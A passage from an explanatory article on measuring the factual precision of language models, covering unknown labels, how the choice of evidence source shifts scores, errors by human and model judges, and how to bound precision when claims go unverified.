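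Min, Edemacu and colleagues found a similar weakness with real lists of papers from conference proceedings. Haiku, when given the rule but not asked to reason, recognised 99% of the complete indexes and 3% of the partial ones. Qwen answered "unknown" for every list, including the complete ones. Larger models may do better, but evaluators checking thousands of claims often use small ones to save money. Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by stating the coverage in the evidence itself, for example "complete list of winners up to 2025" or "ten search results, not a full list".

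### Two opposite instructions

Evaluators can also decide in advance what silence in the evidence means and instruct the judge accordingly. Two studies from 2026 give opposite instructions. In LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski tell the judge that "absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence" and allow it to refute a claim only if a statement in the evidence contradicts it. A program then searches the judge's explanations for refuted claims for phrases such as "does not mention" and changes those verdicts to insufficient. It changed 2.3% of the initial refutations.

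In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 718 scientific claims, such as whether one protein activates another or whether an object is a planet orbiting a particular star. They borrow from hypothesis testing and place the burden of proof on the claim, so a judge may refute it when a thorough search finds nothing to support it. "Refute" here means that the evidence doesn't warrant accepting the claim, which is weaker than saying the claim is false.

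The thoroughness of the search matters a great deal. On 406 claims about proteins, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the database curators 60.3% of the time when it read one abstract that experts had cited. Agreement fell to 52.2% when it read five abstracts from an automatic search instead. Both times, the model refuted too many claims because it treated a failure to find support as a refutation. The researchers' own system, ProClaim, keeps searching until a separate component rates the evidence as sufficient or until it has completed four rounds. It agreed with the curators on 80% of the claims in one of the two protein datasets and 78% in the other.

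These results don't show that refutation from silence is safe in general. Every claim in the test is labelled "support" or "refute" based on curators' records, so "unknown" is never the correct label. Ai and colleagues therefore could not measure how often their instruction leads a judge to refute a true claim that nobody has studied.

A short calculation shows when silence is informative. Suppose a share p of similar claims are true, and a search finds support for a true claim with probability c and never finds support for a false one. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the claim is true is p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)].

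Suppose 80% of a model's claims of some kind are true, and let c be the share of those true claims that a search would find evidence for. If c is 95%, a claim for which the search finds nothing has a 17% chance of being true. If c is 30%, the chance is 74%, and a judge who labels such claims false will be wrong about three times in four. The value of c depends both on whether anyone wrote the fact down and on whether the search would reach it, so reading five abstracts instead of fifty lowers c even if the literature is excellent.

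The ProClaim instruction is defensible when c is high, as it may be for a well-studied protein, and the user wants to decide whether to accept a claim. A curator is right to keep an unproven interaction out of a database, whether it is false or only undemonstrated. The instruction would be a poor one for counting a model's errors about Elena Marsh. Many people have children whom no web page mentions, so failing to find Daniel is only weak evidence that the model is wrong about him.

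LLMpedia's instruction suits that task better, but it also has a drawback. Read literally, it prevents a judge from using a complete list of Nobel Prize winners to refute a false claim that someone won, because the list doesn't mention that person. It therefore lowers the share of claims marked false. An evaluator could let judges refute claims using lists known to be complete, and use a separate label such as "no support after a thorough search" for other cases. Readers could then decide whether to count those claims as errors.

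### A million articles checked against limited evidence

The evidence is silent more often when it covers less of what the model wrote. LLMpedia shows this on a large scale. Saeed and Razniewski started with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia article about him from memory, with links to other subjects. Software removed duplicates and generic links such as "engineer", and the model then wrote articles on the remaining subjects. Repeating this produced 1,008,947 articles, some six links away from Bush. About 96% of the accepted subjects were at least four links away.

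Checking every article would have been expensive, so the judge, GPT-4.1 nano, checked only samples. It extracted up to ten claims from each sampled article and compared them with either the subject's full Wikipedia article or up to three web pages. The web pages came mainly from a list of 133 trusted domains that included Britannica, NASA, Reuters and several universities. The web search excluded Wikipedia and its copies. It used only the subject's name, so nothing in the model's article could steer it towards pages that agreed with the article.

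| Sample | Evidence | Subjects with evidence | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link from Bush | Wikipedia | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 links | Wikipedia | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 links | Wikipedia | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 links | Wikipedia | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 links | Wikipedia | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
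| 6 links | Wikipedia | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random | Wikipedia | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Random | Trusted websites | 779 of 1,000 | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
| Random, not in Wikipedia | Trusted websites | 311 of 433 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The percentages cover only subjects for which the search found usable evidence. In the random sample, 433 of the 1,000 subjects had no Wikipedia article, so the 68.4% excludes them. If we count every claim about them as unknown, Wikipedia confirms only about 39% of the claims in an average article, contradicts fewer than 1% and leaves about 60% unknown.

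As distance from Bush increases, true claims fall from 94.0% to 56.0% and unknown claims rise from 4.0% to 43.0%. The first row covers only ten articles and at most 100 claims, so its 2.0% false rate may represent two errors. The trend holds without that row, since the true share still falls by almost 29 points between two links and six, while the false share barely changes.

Topic matters as well as distance. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote articles on the US civil rights movement and on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. Wikipedia covered 83.0% of the civil rights subjects and 70.3% of the Dutch colonisation subjects. The share of claims labelled unknown was 17.4% for civil rights and 24.8% for Dutch colonisation, but the share labelled false was 2.3% for both.

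### Whether the model is less accurate on obscure subjects

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model makes no more false statements about obscure subjects than about well-known ones, and that the evidence doesn't cover all of the model's knowledge. They attribute the gap between benchmark scores and their results to this poor coverage rather than to hallucination. In their companion paper about the website, they are more cautious in one place, writing that the unknown claims could be rare knowledge or plausible hallucination and that the evidence isn't enough to determine which. Later in that paper they return to the stronger conclusion.

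The published figures fit both explanations. The number of claims marked false depends on how many errors the model makes and how many of those the evidence contradicts. If the model makes more errors but the evidence contradicts a smaller share of them, the share of claims marked false can stay the same. The table below uses invented error rates to reproduce the published results.

| | 1 link away | 6 links away, errors still rare | 6 links away, errors common |
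|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are actually false | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| False claims that the evidence contradicts | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| True claims that the evidence confirms | 98% | 58% | 70% |
| Resulting labels: true / false / unknown | 94% / 2% / 4% | 56% / 1% / 43% | 56% / 1% / 43% |

The last two columns give identical labels, although the model makes five times as many errors in one as in the other. An evaluator who sees only the labels can't tell which column is correct.

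Some evidence supports the authors' view. If the model often got birth years or locations wrong for obscure subjects, Wikipedia would contradict many of those errors, since it usually gives such details. The share of claims labelled false would then probably rise with distance, but it doesn't. The results from trusted websites also support the view. These sites confirmed 57.6% of claims about subjects missing from Wikipedia, and the published totals imply a share of about 56% for subjects that Wikipedia covers. Absence from Wikipedia alone doesn't seem to make the model's claims harder to confirm.

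However, this evidence mostly concerns facts that the sources mention. Those facts may also be the easiest for a model to get right, because they are more likely to appear in its training data. If a model invents an award, colleague or early job for an obscure chemist, a short article about the chemist probably won't cover that topic at all, and LLMpedia's instruction then requires the label "insufficient". The last column of the table is right only if most of the extra errors are of this kind, which is quite plausible when a model has to fill a whole article about someone it knows little about.

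The samples also leave out many of the most obscure subjects. Of the 200 subjects six links away, 98 had no Wikipedia article. Of the 433 subjects in the random sample that were missing from Wikipedia, 122 had no usable web evidence either. If the model makes up the most claims about subjects that hardly anyone has written about, the table leaves out most of those claims.

Even among the claims that the judge could decide, the trend depends on how we average the results. Saeed and Razniewski calculate decided-only precision for each article and then average across articles. That average falls from 97.9% at one link to 96.5% at six, so the error rate rises from 2.1% to 3.5%. If we instead divide the average false share by the average share of decided claims, the error rate falls from 2.1% at one link to 1.8% at six. The results differ because the first method gives an article with one decided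 claim as much weight as an article with ten. Both changes are small, and the judge's refutations matched human labels less often than its other verdicts did, so neither calculation is strong evidence of whether accuracy changes with distance.

The data therefore support the narrower conclusion that GPT-5-mini rarely contradicts the facts Wikipedia covers about obscure subjects. They don't show how accurate the model is about everything else.

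### Changing the source

The Wikipedia and website rows for the random sample are hard to compare because they cover different subjects. Another test in LLMpedia used the same 1,000 titles, taken from the most-edited on Wikipedia, for both sources. With Wikipedia as the evidence, 86.0% of GPT-5-mini's claims were true, 0.8% false and 13.3% unknown. With trusted websites, 76.3% were true, 0.7% false and 23.0% unknown. Switching from Wikipedia to websites moved almost ten per cent of the claims from true to unknown and hardly changed the false share.

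The same test included Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia published by xAI. Its true share was 79.1% with Wikipedia as the evidence and 73.4% with trusted websites. GPT-5-mini's lead over Grokipedia shrank from 6.9 to 2.9 percentage points when the evidence changed.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, changing the evidence affected precision far more than changing the training did. The researchers checked biographies of 489 people written by Llama 3.1 8B and by versions of it that had gone through five kinds of training meant to make models more factual. For the original model, precision was 35.1% when claims were checked with web search and 14.0% when they were checked against the person's Wikipedia article. The average number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 5.5. Switching from web search to Wikipedia lowered precision by about twenty percentage points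 for every version that wrote at length. With web search, the best and worst of those versions were only seven points apart.

Precision fell this much because the study uses VeriScore, which counts unsettled claims as unsupported. The web also supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported. Most of the claims that lost support probably did so because the articles left out the relevant facts.

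Changing the evidence source also changed the ranking. Models trained with FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the original model when the evidence came from web search, but above it when the evidence came from Wikipedia. FactGRPO's improvement with Wikipedia was statistically significant, so a researcher who had used only Wikipedia might have reported that this training worked.

The two studies differ on whether Wikipedia or the web confirms more claims, but they also used each source differently. LLMpedia's judge received the whole Wikipedia article, or up to three web pages found by searching for the subject's name. In the biography study, the judge received short passages from a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, selected by keyword, or ten web results found by searching for each claim separately. A search for one claim can find a page about a minor job or award that general pages about the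 person don't mention. To interpret a score based on claims "checked against the web", readers therefore need to know what the evaluator searched for, how many pages the judge saw, when the search took place and how many subjects had no evidence.

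## Assigning the labels and testing the people or models that assign them

After the evaluator chooses the labels and the evidence, a judge, either a person or a model, labels each prediction. A person may overlook the one sentence that settles a claim, and a model may call a claim false because the evidence doesn't mention it. These mistakes change the score of the model being tested, so the evaluator needs to know how often the judge makes each kind.

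### From an answer to a label

Suppose a model writes that Elena Marsh, the fictional botanist, "was born in York and later worked at Kew". The evaluator splits this into two claims, each with her full name, and then looks for evidence. Searching for "Elena Marsh born in York" favours pages that mention York, including pages about some other Elena Marsh. Saeed and Razniewski avoid this by searching only for the subject's name, but this may miss pages about minor facts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each claim into keywords, including its dates and figures. This finds more specific pages, but a wrong date in the claim can skew the results. A compromise is to search for the subject and the relation without the predicted value, as in "Elena Marsh birthplace".

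The judge then compares the claim with the evidence, and should see little else. Niwa and colleagues gave six models a claim and the passage that human annotators had quoted, then repeated the test with the original question and the full answer added. With these additions, the share of claims that LLM-jp-4, a small Japanese model, labelled supported rose from 54% to 93%, although it was instructed to judge only the claim. The other three small models also became much less accurate, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost far less accuracy. The small models seem to have treated the full answer as evidence for its own claims.

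The judge should record each label with the passage it is based on, the source and the date, so that a second person can check the label without repeating the search. If several people judge each claim, the evaluator needs a rule for combining their labels, and that rule affects how many claims are labelled unknown.

### Human labels at $7.50 a claim

JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese test set that Niwa and colleagues published in October 2026, is an example of careful human labelling. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, had two of eleven language models answer each question, and split the 170 answers into claims. For each claim, they collected up to ten web pages from 1,397 approved domains, including government sites, newspapers and listed companies. They excluded two fact-checking sites because their articles might have revealed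 the verdict. Three professional annotators then independently labelled every claim using the same pages.

Of the 1,913 claims, 929 were supported and 250 refuted. The pages didn't contain enough information to settle another 559. The remaining 175 couldn't be evaluated because they were opinions, hypotheticals or remarks by the model about what it could not discuss. Only two claims in the whole set had no page to check, so failed searches explain almost none of the 559.

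Each label holds for a stated date, normally the day the researchers collected the evidence. For example, the claim that there is normally a fee for calling an ambulance in Japan is labelled refuted as of 15 February 2026. The dates matter because the answers to 46% of the questions could change. They can also put older models at a disadvantage. One of the eleven models is a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so some of its refuted claims may have been true when it was trained.

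The annotators spent 294 hours, about three minutes per label, and the three labels for each claim cost about $7.50 in total.

Niwa and colleagues combine the three annotators' labels with a rule that a verdict with evidence outranks "not enough information". If one annotator finds a passage that supports a claim and the other two find nothing, the claim counts as supported, because a passage that two people overlooked is still evidence. If the annotators split between supported and refuted, the majority decides.

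The rule also shrinks the unknown class. Suppose 100 claims have evidence that is hard to find, and each of three annotators finds it 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote would leave about 35 of these claims unknown. The rule would leave about six, because a claim stays unknown only if all three annotators miss the evidence. Now suppose the pages don't settle another 100 claims, and each annotator wrongly sees a verdict in 5% of them. A majority vote would give a verdict to about one of these claims, and the rule would give one to about 14.

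Both effects make the unknown class smaller, but only the first makes the labels more accurate. An evaluator can limit the second effect by having another person read every passage that only one annotator relied on.

Another of the researchers' rules can make the unknown class larger. They ignore the label for claims that are impossible to evaluate unless all three annotators choose it. If two annotators choose it because they consider a claim an opinion, and the third chooses "not enough information", the claim becomes unknown.

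The guidelines also make an exception for claims that something has not happened, such as that Japan's weather agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. Annotators label such a claim supported if none of the pages mentions the event. No passage supports these labels, which undermines the reason for letting them take priority over "not enough information". LLMpedia's judge would have to label the same claims insufficient because it may not draw conclusions from missing information.

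As a check, two more people relabelled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. They saw each claim with the passage used for the original judgement, so the agreement shows that people interpreted the passages similarly. The check couldn't detect cases where the first annotators missed a better passage.

### Judges that turn silence into refutation

At $7.50 a claim, checking ten claims from each of LLMpedia's million articles would cost about $75 million, so evaluators usually have a model check claims instead. Model judges make several kinds of error, some of which raise the score while others lower it.

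Saeed and Razniewski gave their judge worked examples of the rule against refuting from silence. In one, the evidence includes a statement that there is no mention of the Bauhaus, and the correct label for a claim of Bauhaus influence is still "insufficient". The judge must also give a confidence and an explanation for every verdict, and name the type of error for every refutation, such as a wrong date or a wrong person. One of the listed types, "fabricated entity", fits badly with the rest. Sources rarely state that something doesn't exist, so a judge who uses this type will often be refuting from silence.

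A judge can also make this error without misreading any of the evidence. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested several judges on 2,035 scientific and medical claims, with five retrieved sentences for each. One judge was a small model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Of the 1,025 claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence", the system labelled 531 contradicted, 447 supported and 47 correctly.

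In most of these errors the model had rated the sentences as more than 90% neutral. The trouble came from how the researchers combined its ratings. They ignored the neutral probability and compared the other two, using

share for contradiction = contradiction / (support + contradiction),

and labelled a claim contradicted if this share reached 0.52. Suppose the sentences are 97% neutral, 1.2% supporting and 1.8% contradicting. The share is 1.8/3.0, or 60%, so the claim counts as contradicted even though the model found almost nothing relevant. The researchers had chosen the threshold on a set of claims that were all either supported or contradicted, where every answer of "not enough evidence" was an error. An evaluator who tunes a judge on claims like these teaches it never to answer "unknown".

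### Judges that answer "unknown" despite sufficient evidence

Two of the three language models in the same experiment mostly made the opposite error. One of them, Qwen3 8B, answered "not enough evidence" for 289 of the 858 supported claims, or 34%. Some of these answers may have been justified, because the five sentences didn't always include the relevant one. On a separate set of claims, the five sentences included none of the annotated evidence about 6% of the time.

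Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule, which accepted a verdict only if the language model and the inference model agreed and otherwise returned "not enough evidence". With Qwen3, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overrode 133 correct ones. Returning "unknown" when the models disagreed was usually wrong here, although it is often treated as the safe answer when judges disagree.

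In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced why claims were wrongly labelled "not enough information". They used Qwen 3.5 9B to judge 293 claims and searched very small collections of evidence, so that the right passages nearly always reached the model. Thirty-four claims that should have been labelled supported or refuted were still labelled "not enough information". For 33 of them, the model had received all the evidence that the dataset's annotators had used. The model itself abstained on 15 of these. On the other 18 it gave a verdict, but a program replaced it because the model's reply broke one of the system's validation rules.

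Eight of the 18 came from a rule about claims that report what somebody said. The program looked for words such as "declared", so it triggered a review of a claim that a first coronavirus case "had been declared" in Milwaukee County, and the review threw out a correct refutation. It also mistook the noun "states" for a verb of speech in a claim that 35% of revenue goes to states. In five other cases, the judge correctly reasoned that the claim was false but entered "supported" as its verdict. The program detected the contradiction and changed the label to unknown, when it could have changed it to false.

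The program replaced 18 verdicts, of which ten had been right and eight wrong. The final labels alone don't distinguish these replacements from the judge's own refusals, so saving the judge's first answer as well is useful.

Some of the judge's refusals look defensible. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the judge did not count this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. The reference label was "refuted", but a film can be both. In four other cases the judge did not take a simple further step, such as dividing two stated numbers to check a percentage.

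A larger model used as a judge may decline to give a verdict more often. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave two sizes of Qwen 3.5 the same evidence for 300 claims from AVeriTeC. The 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 claims and the 27-billion-parameter model on 156, because the larger one answered "not enough information" 151 times and the smaller one 93 times. When the larger model did decide, it was right in 81% of cases, compared with 75% for the smaller one.

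One claim in the test was that two named men had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence said that "the pair" had each received eight months for throwing bacon, but didn't name them. The smaller model labelled the claim as supported, as the dataset did, but the larger one did not, because the names were missing from the evidence. Which model was wrong depends on how much inference the evaluator allows, and the judge's instructions should specify that.

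### Judges that decide without evidence

The same researchers replaced the evidence for all 300 claims with passages that people had written for other claims on similar topics, so the correct answer should nearly always have been "not enough information". The 9-billion-parameter judge still labelled 43 claims as supported or refuted, and the 27-billion-parameter judge labelled 21 that way.

Pavlíček and colleagues warn that this is not purely an error rate. The smaller model's verdicts were not arbitrary, since 27 of the 43 matched the dataset's label. A passage written for one claim can happen to bear on another, and the judge may have known some answers from its training.

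When an evaluator labels a prediction from memory, the label no longer describes what the evidence supports, even if it is correct. The check is also no longer independent, because the evaluator may share the tested model's mistakes.

Requiring a quotation does not reliably prevent unsupported verdicts. The researchers also tested a procedure in which models had to back each verdict with a passage, a second reading by a model had to confirm it, and a program checked that the quotation was genuine. With the evidence withheld, the version built on the 9-billion-parameter model still reached 38 verdicts. In one, it judged false the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365 whose only connection to the claim was the number.

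Judges are most likely to err when the passages are about the right subject. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, 65 claims about Wikipedia topics had the reference label "not enough information". For 39 of them, the small evidence collection contained nothing on the subject, and the judge got one wrong. For the other 26, it contained passages about a closely related claim, and the judge got 15 wrong. This difference suggests that a test with obviously irrelevant passages is too easy. When Pavlíček and colleagues let the system search all of Wikipedia, it got 51 of the 65 wrong, nearly always by labelling the claim as supported or refuted. Some of those verdicts may be correct, since Wikipedia could contain evidence that the dataset's annotators missed.

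Legal citations give a harder version of the test, because whoever judges a claim reads the whole source. Demir and Canbaz (2026) built 3,396 short claims about what New York's highest court said in 85 decisions for *When Citations Mislead?*. The decisions supported a quarter of the claims. A model made the rest by altering supported claims so that the decision either contradicted them or didn't contain the information, and the researchers labelled the second kind "not found". The altered claims kept the decision's vocabulary but added, for example, a precedent the court never cited or a plausible date missing from the text.

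The best of seven models reached 97% accuracy when given the full decision. But the models were worse at detecting missing support than contradiction, and they sometimes marked claims as supported when nothing in the decision supported them. Invented but plausible citations caused the largest drop in performance.

Some of these labels are open to argument. A court decision is a complete record of what it cites, so a claim that the court relied on a precedent the text never mentions could fairly count as refuted. A claim about a hearing date that the decision omits is different, because the hearing did take place on some date. This distinction determines whether an evaluator counting a model's errors labels the claim false or unknown, but it hardly matters to a lawyer checking a citation, since the source doesn't support the claim in either case.

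### What an audit of 300 claims showed

A second model is a weak check on the first. When Pavlíček and colleagues compared the larger Qwen judge with Google's Gemma 4 31B, both were wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of those. Models from different companies can therefore agree because they share a bias, in this case a tendency to leave claims undecided, so evaluators need people to label at least a sample of the claims.

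*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* includes an audit of VeriScore's automatic verifier. Two of the researchers separately labelled the same 300 claims, using up to ten search results per claim and without seeing the automatic labels. They could answer "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell", and the analysis combined the last two because VeriScore does. They agreed on 203 claims. Among these, their label matched VeriScore's for about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

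About a third of the rejected claims in this group were therefore supported, so VeriScore probably understates precision. In the biographies by the original Llama model, it accepted an average of 12.0 claims out of 27.6, or 43%. If the audit's error rates applied to those biographies, about 62% of their claims would be supported.

That figure is rough because the audit drew equal numbers of claims from each combination of verdict and relevance to the prompt, and real biographies have a different mix. The 97% and 65% also leave out every claim on which the two people disagreed. Judging from the published rates, VeriScore accepted about 120 of the 203 remaining claims and rejected about 80. The original sample had roughly equal numbers of both, so most of the claims left out were ones VeriScore had rejected. People tend to disagree about difficult claims, so the 65% probably applies to the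 rejected claims that were easier to judge.

### Errors that cancel in a sample but not in the results

Saeed and Razniewski audited LLMpedia's judge on 99 claims that it had checked against Wikipedia, 33 each labelled supported, refuted and insufficient. One expert read the evidence and the judge's verdict, then either agreed or chose another label. Seeing the verdict first may have encouraged agreement. The expert labelled 37 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 insufficient. In a smaller audit with web evidence, which began with ten claims per label, the totals became 13 supported, 7 refuted and 10 insufficient. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the disagreements largely cancel out, so the reported share of true claims, 68.4%, is reliable.

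The conclusion doesn't follow, because the audit has a very different mix of labels from the articles. A third of the claims in the audit are refuted, but the judge labelled only 1.2% of the claims in the random sample of articles as refuted.

A table of the expert's labels makes the effect visible. According to the paper, the expert agreed with 87.9% of the supported verdicts and 93.9% of the insufficient ones, which is 29 and 31 claims. The paper also gives 81.8% agreement on refuted verdicts. That would be 27 claims, but the expert called only 24 claims refuted in total, so one of these two figures must be wrong. If the total of 24 is right and all of those claims came from the judge's refutations, the other figures allow only one table:

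| Judge's label | Expert: supported | Expert: refuted | Expert: insufficient | Judge's share in the articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 0 | 4 | 68.4% |
| Refuted | 6 | 24 | 3 | 1.2% |
| Insufficient | 2 | 0 | 31 | 30.5% |

In the audit, the supported class loses four claims and gains eight, six of them from the refuted row, so its total rises from 33 to 37. In the articles, the refuted row holds only 1.2% of the claims, and moving 6/33 of them adds just 0.2 percentage points to the supported share. The insufficient row adds another 1.8 points, while the supported row loses 4/33 of its 68.4%, or 8.3 points. The share of true claims therefore falls from 68.4% to about 62%, although the audit's totals suggested that the judge had found too few true claims. The unknown share rises from 30.5% to about 37%.

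This result hardly depends on how we fill in the refuted row, because so few claims in the articles belong to it, but it depends heavily on four claims in the supported row. That row has only 33 claims, so the judge's real error rate for the supported label could be anywhere from about 3% to 28%.

The share of false claims is even less certain. It falls from 1.2% to 0.9% in this calculation because the expert overturned some refutations and the table has no refuted claims in the other two rows. If the expert had refuted just one of the 33 supported claims, the estimate would have risen by two percentage points, to more than three times its value. Finding no such case among 33 supported claims is compatible with a rate of up to about 9%.

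The table also casts doubt on Saeed and Razniewski's explanation for the judge's weaker record on refutations. They attribute it to confusion between evidence that contradicts a claim and evidence that merely doesn't mention it. If that were the main cause, most of the overturned refutations would have been changed to "insufficient", but six of the nine were changed to "supported".

### Tests to run before trusting a judge

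An evaluator should begin with a three-by-three table that compares the judge's labels with those of people who haven't seen them. An overall agreement rate is not enough, since it hides which labels the judge confuses. The figures that Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues published are enough to fill in the table for Qwen3 8B, which agreed with the reference labels on 81% of the claims:

| Reference label | Judge: supported | Judge: refuted | Judge: unknown |
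|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (858) | 540 | 29 | 289 |
| Refuted (152) | 2 | 121 | 29 |
| Unknown (1,025) | 35 | 7 | 983 |

The judge hardly ever accepts a refuted claim. Its main error is labelling supported claims unknown, which would make a score based on its labels too low under strict precision. The evaluator could rewrite the instructions about inference or have people recheck some of the unknown claims. A judge with the same 81% agreement but most of its errors in the bottom-left cell, where refuted claims are accepted, would need the opposite treatment.

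The judge should label each claim twice, with the passages in a different order the second time. In the larger of the two experiments on AVeriTeC claims, Pavlíček and colleagues asked the 9-billion-parameter judge about each claim five times with reordered passages, and it gave the same verdict every time for only 200 of 300 claims. If two models' scores differ by less than the judge's verdicts vary, the difference is weak evidence that one model is better.

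The next test withholds evidence from the judge. The evaluator takes claims that the judge labelled correctly with full evidence and removes the passages that settle them, leaving other passages about the same person or event. A person should confirm that the remaining passages don't settle the claim, which avoids the ambiguity in the 43 verdicts above. The judge should then answer "unknown". The evaluator can also check whether the judge relies on memory by changing a detail in the evidence, such as a birth year, and seeing whether the verdict follows the altered passage. These results should be reported with the full-evidence results, because a judge that always answers "unknown" would pass the withheld-evidence test.

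Finally, the evaluator has to reweight the error rates to match the label shares in the real material. If people audited a sample of each of the judge's labels, as with LLMpedia, the evaluator weights each row of the table by how often the judge used that label. If the table comes from a test set with reference labels, as with Qwen3, the evaluator has to assume what the real shares might be and calculate what the judge would report.

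Suppose 70% of a model's claims are supported, 1% refuted and 29% unknown, and that the judge, Qwen3, makes errors at the rates in its table. Out of 10,000 claims, it would correctly label about 80 of the 100 refuted ones as refuted, but it would also give that label to about 237 supported claims and 20 unknown ones. It would report 3.4% of the claims as refuted when the real figure is 1%. Only about a quarter of those labels would be right, compared with 77% in the test set. The share is lower at the same error rates because supported claims outnumber refuted ones by 70 to 1 in the model's output, but by fewer than 6 to 1 in the test set.

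## Calculating precision when some predictions are unknown

The judge's labels divide the N predictions into T true, F false and U unknown ones. To calculate precision from these counts, the evaluator has to make an assumption about how many of the U unknown predictions are actually true.

| Measure | Formula | Assumption about the unknown predictions | Result for 60 true, 5 false, 35 unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
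| Strict precision | T/N | None are true | 60% |
| Decided-only precision | T/(T + F) | They are true as often as the decided ones | 92% |
| Precision bounds | T/N to (T + U)/N | None needed | 60% to 95% |

The assumptions matter only for estimating how many of the model's predictions are true. The evidence supports exactly 60% of the predictions. All three measures also assume that the judge's labels are correct. If the judge labels false predictions as true, the real precision can be below even the lower bound.

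### When unknown predictions can be left out

Let D be decided-only precision, and let q be the share of unknown predictions that are true. The model has made T + qU true predictions in all. Since T equals D(N − U), its real precision P is

P = D − (U/N)(D − q).

Decided-only precision is therefore too high by the share of unknown predictions multiplied by the difference in accuracy between decided and unknown predictions. If 60% of the unknown predictions in the example are true, the difference is 32 points. Since 35% of the predictions are unknown, the error is 11 points and the real precision is 81%. Strict precision is too low by qU/N, which is 21 points here.

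The error in decided-only precision disappears if q equals D. Apart from sampling error, they would be equal if the evaluator picked 65 of 100 predictions at random and checked only those. The other 35 would be unknown only because nobody had checked them. Statisticians call such data "missing at random".

Evidence for true predictions is usually easier to find than evidence against false ones. Suppose a model predicts 100 awards, of which 50 are real. Web pages confirm 35 of the real awards but contradict only one of the false ones, because pages seldom list the awards that somebody did not win. Decided-only precision, which leaves out the unknown predictions, is 35/36, or 97%, but precision over all 100 predictions is 50%.

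Birthplaces cause less trouble, because a page that gives someone's birthplace lets the judge confirm a correct prediction or refute a wrong one. But, as with the empty entries in Freebase, the unknown predictions are mostly about lesser-known people, and the model is probably less reliable on them.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had two annotators recheck 570 statements that their judge had labelled undecidable. The annotators judged 68% of these statements factual for GPT-4o, 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and just over half for two Llama models, an average of 57%. On their benchmark, GPT-4o's strict precision was at least 76% at every level of difficulty, and the larger Llama model's was at least 69%. Decided-only precision cannot be lower than strict precision, so both models' unknown statements seem to have been true less often than their decided ones.

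Decided-only precision can also be too low. For example, if a source gives only a scientist's date of death, the judge can refute a claim that she started a new job ten years after she died, but can't confirm any true claim about her jobs.

Published summaries do not always mention the assumption. Niwa and colleagues write that roughly one in five verifiable claims in their Japanese test set is incorrect, which is the error rate among decided claims. Excluding claims that nobody could evaluate, strict precision (the lower bound) is 53%, decided-only precision is 79%, and the upper bound is 86%.

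### Bounds that need no assumption

The bounds come from work on missing data by the economist Charles Manski. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains them with the law of total probability. A share in a whole population is the weighted average of the share among observed cases and the share among missing ones. For predictions, this means

P = [(T + F)/N] × D + (U/N) × q.

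The labels give every value in this equation except q, which must be between 0 and 1. Precision is therefore at least T/N (when q = 0) and at most (T + U)/N (when q = 1). These bounds differ by U/N, the share of predictions labelled unknown. Labelling 10,000 predictions instead of 100 would not reduce this difference, because the added predictions would include unknown ones at about the same rate.

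According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing data, but gave them up because the results were often very conservative. Manski dates the formal analysis of such bounds to his own work in 1989. He says many researchers still prefer a single estimate, even when it depends on an assumption they cannot defend, a preference he calls "the lure of incredible certitude".

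Cochran's complaint applies here too, since a range from 60% to 95% is not much help to someone choosing between models. But an evaluator can narrow the range by adding assumptions one at a time. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" describes the cost: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. For the same 100 predictions, some possible assumptions give these results:

| Assumption about the 35 unknown predictions | Precision |
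|---|---|
| None | 60% to 95% |
| They are true no more often than the decided ones | 60% to 92% |
| Between 40% and 80% of them are true | 74% to 88% |
| They are true exactly as often as the decided ones | 92% |

Under the second assumption, the true precision lies between strict precision and decided-only precision, so an evaluator who accepts it can report these two scores as the lower and upper limits. This assumption is often reasonable, for the reasons given above. The third assumption needs supporting evidence, such as a closer check of some unknown predictions.

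A second source can also narrow the range. If one source gives bounds of 60% to 95% and another gives 45% to 80% for the same predictions, the real precision must be between 60% and 80%, provided the labels are right.

### Native languages missing from Wikidata

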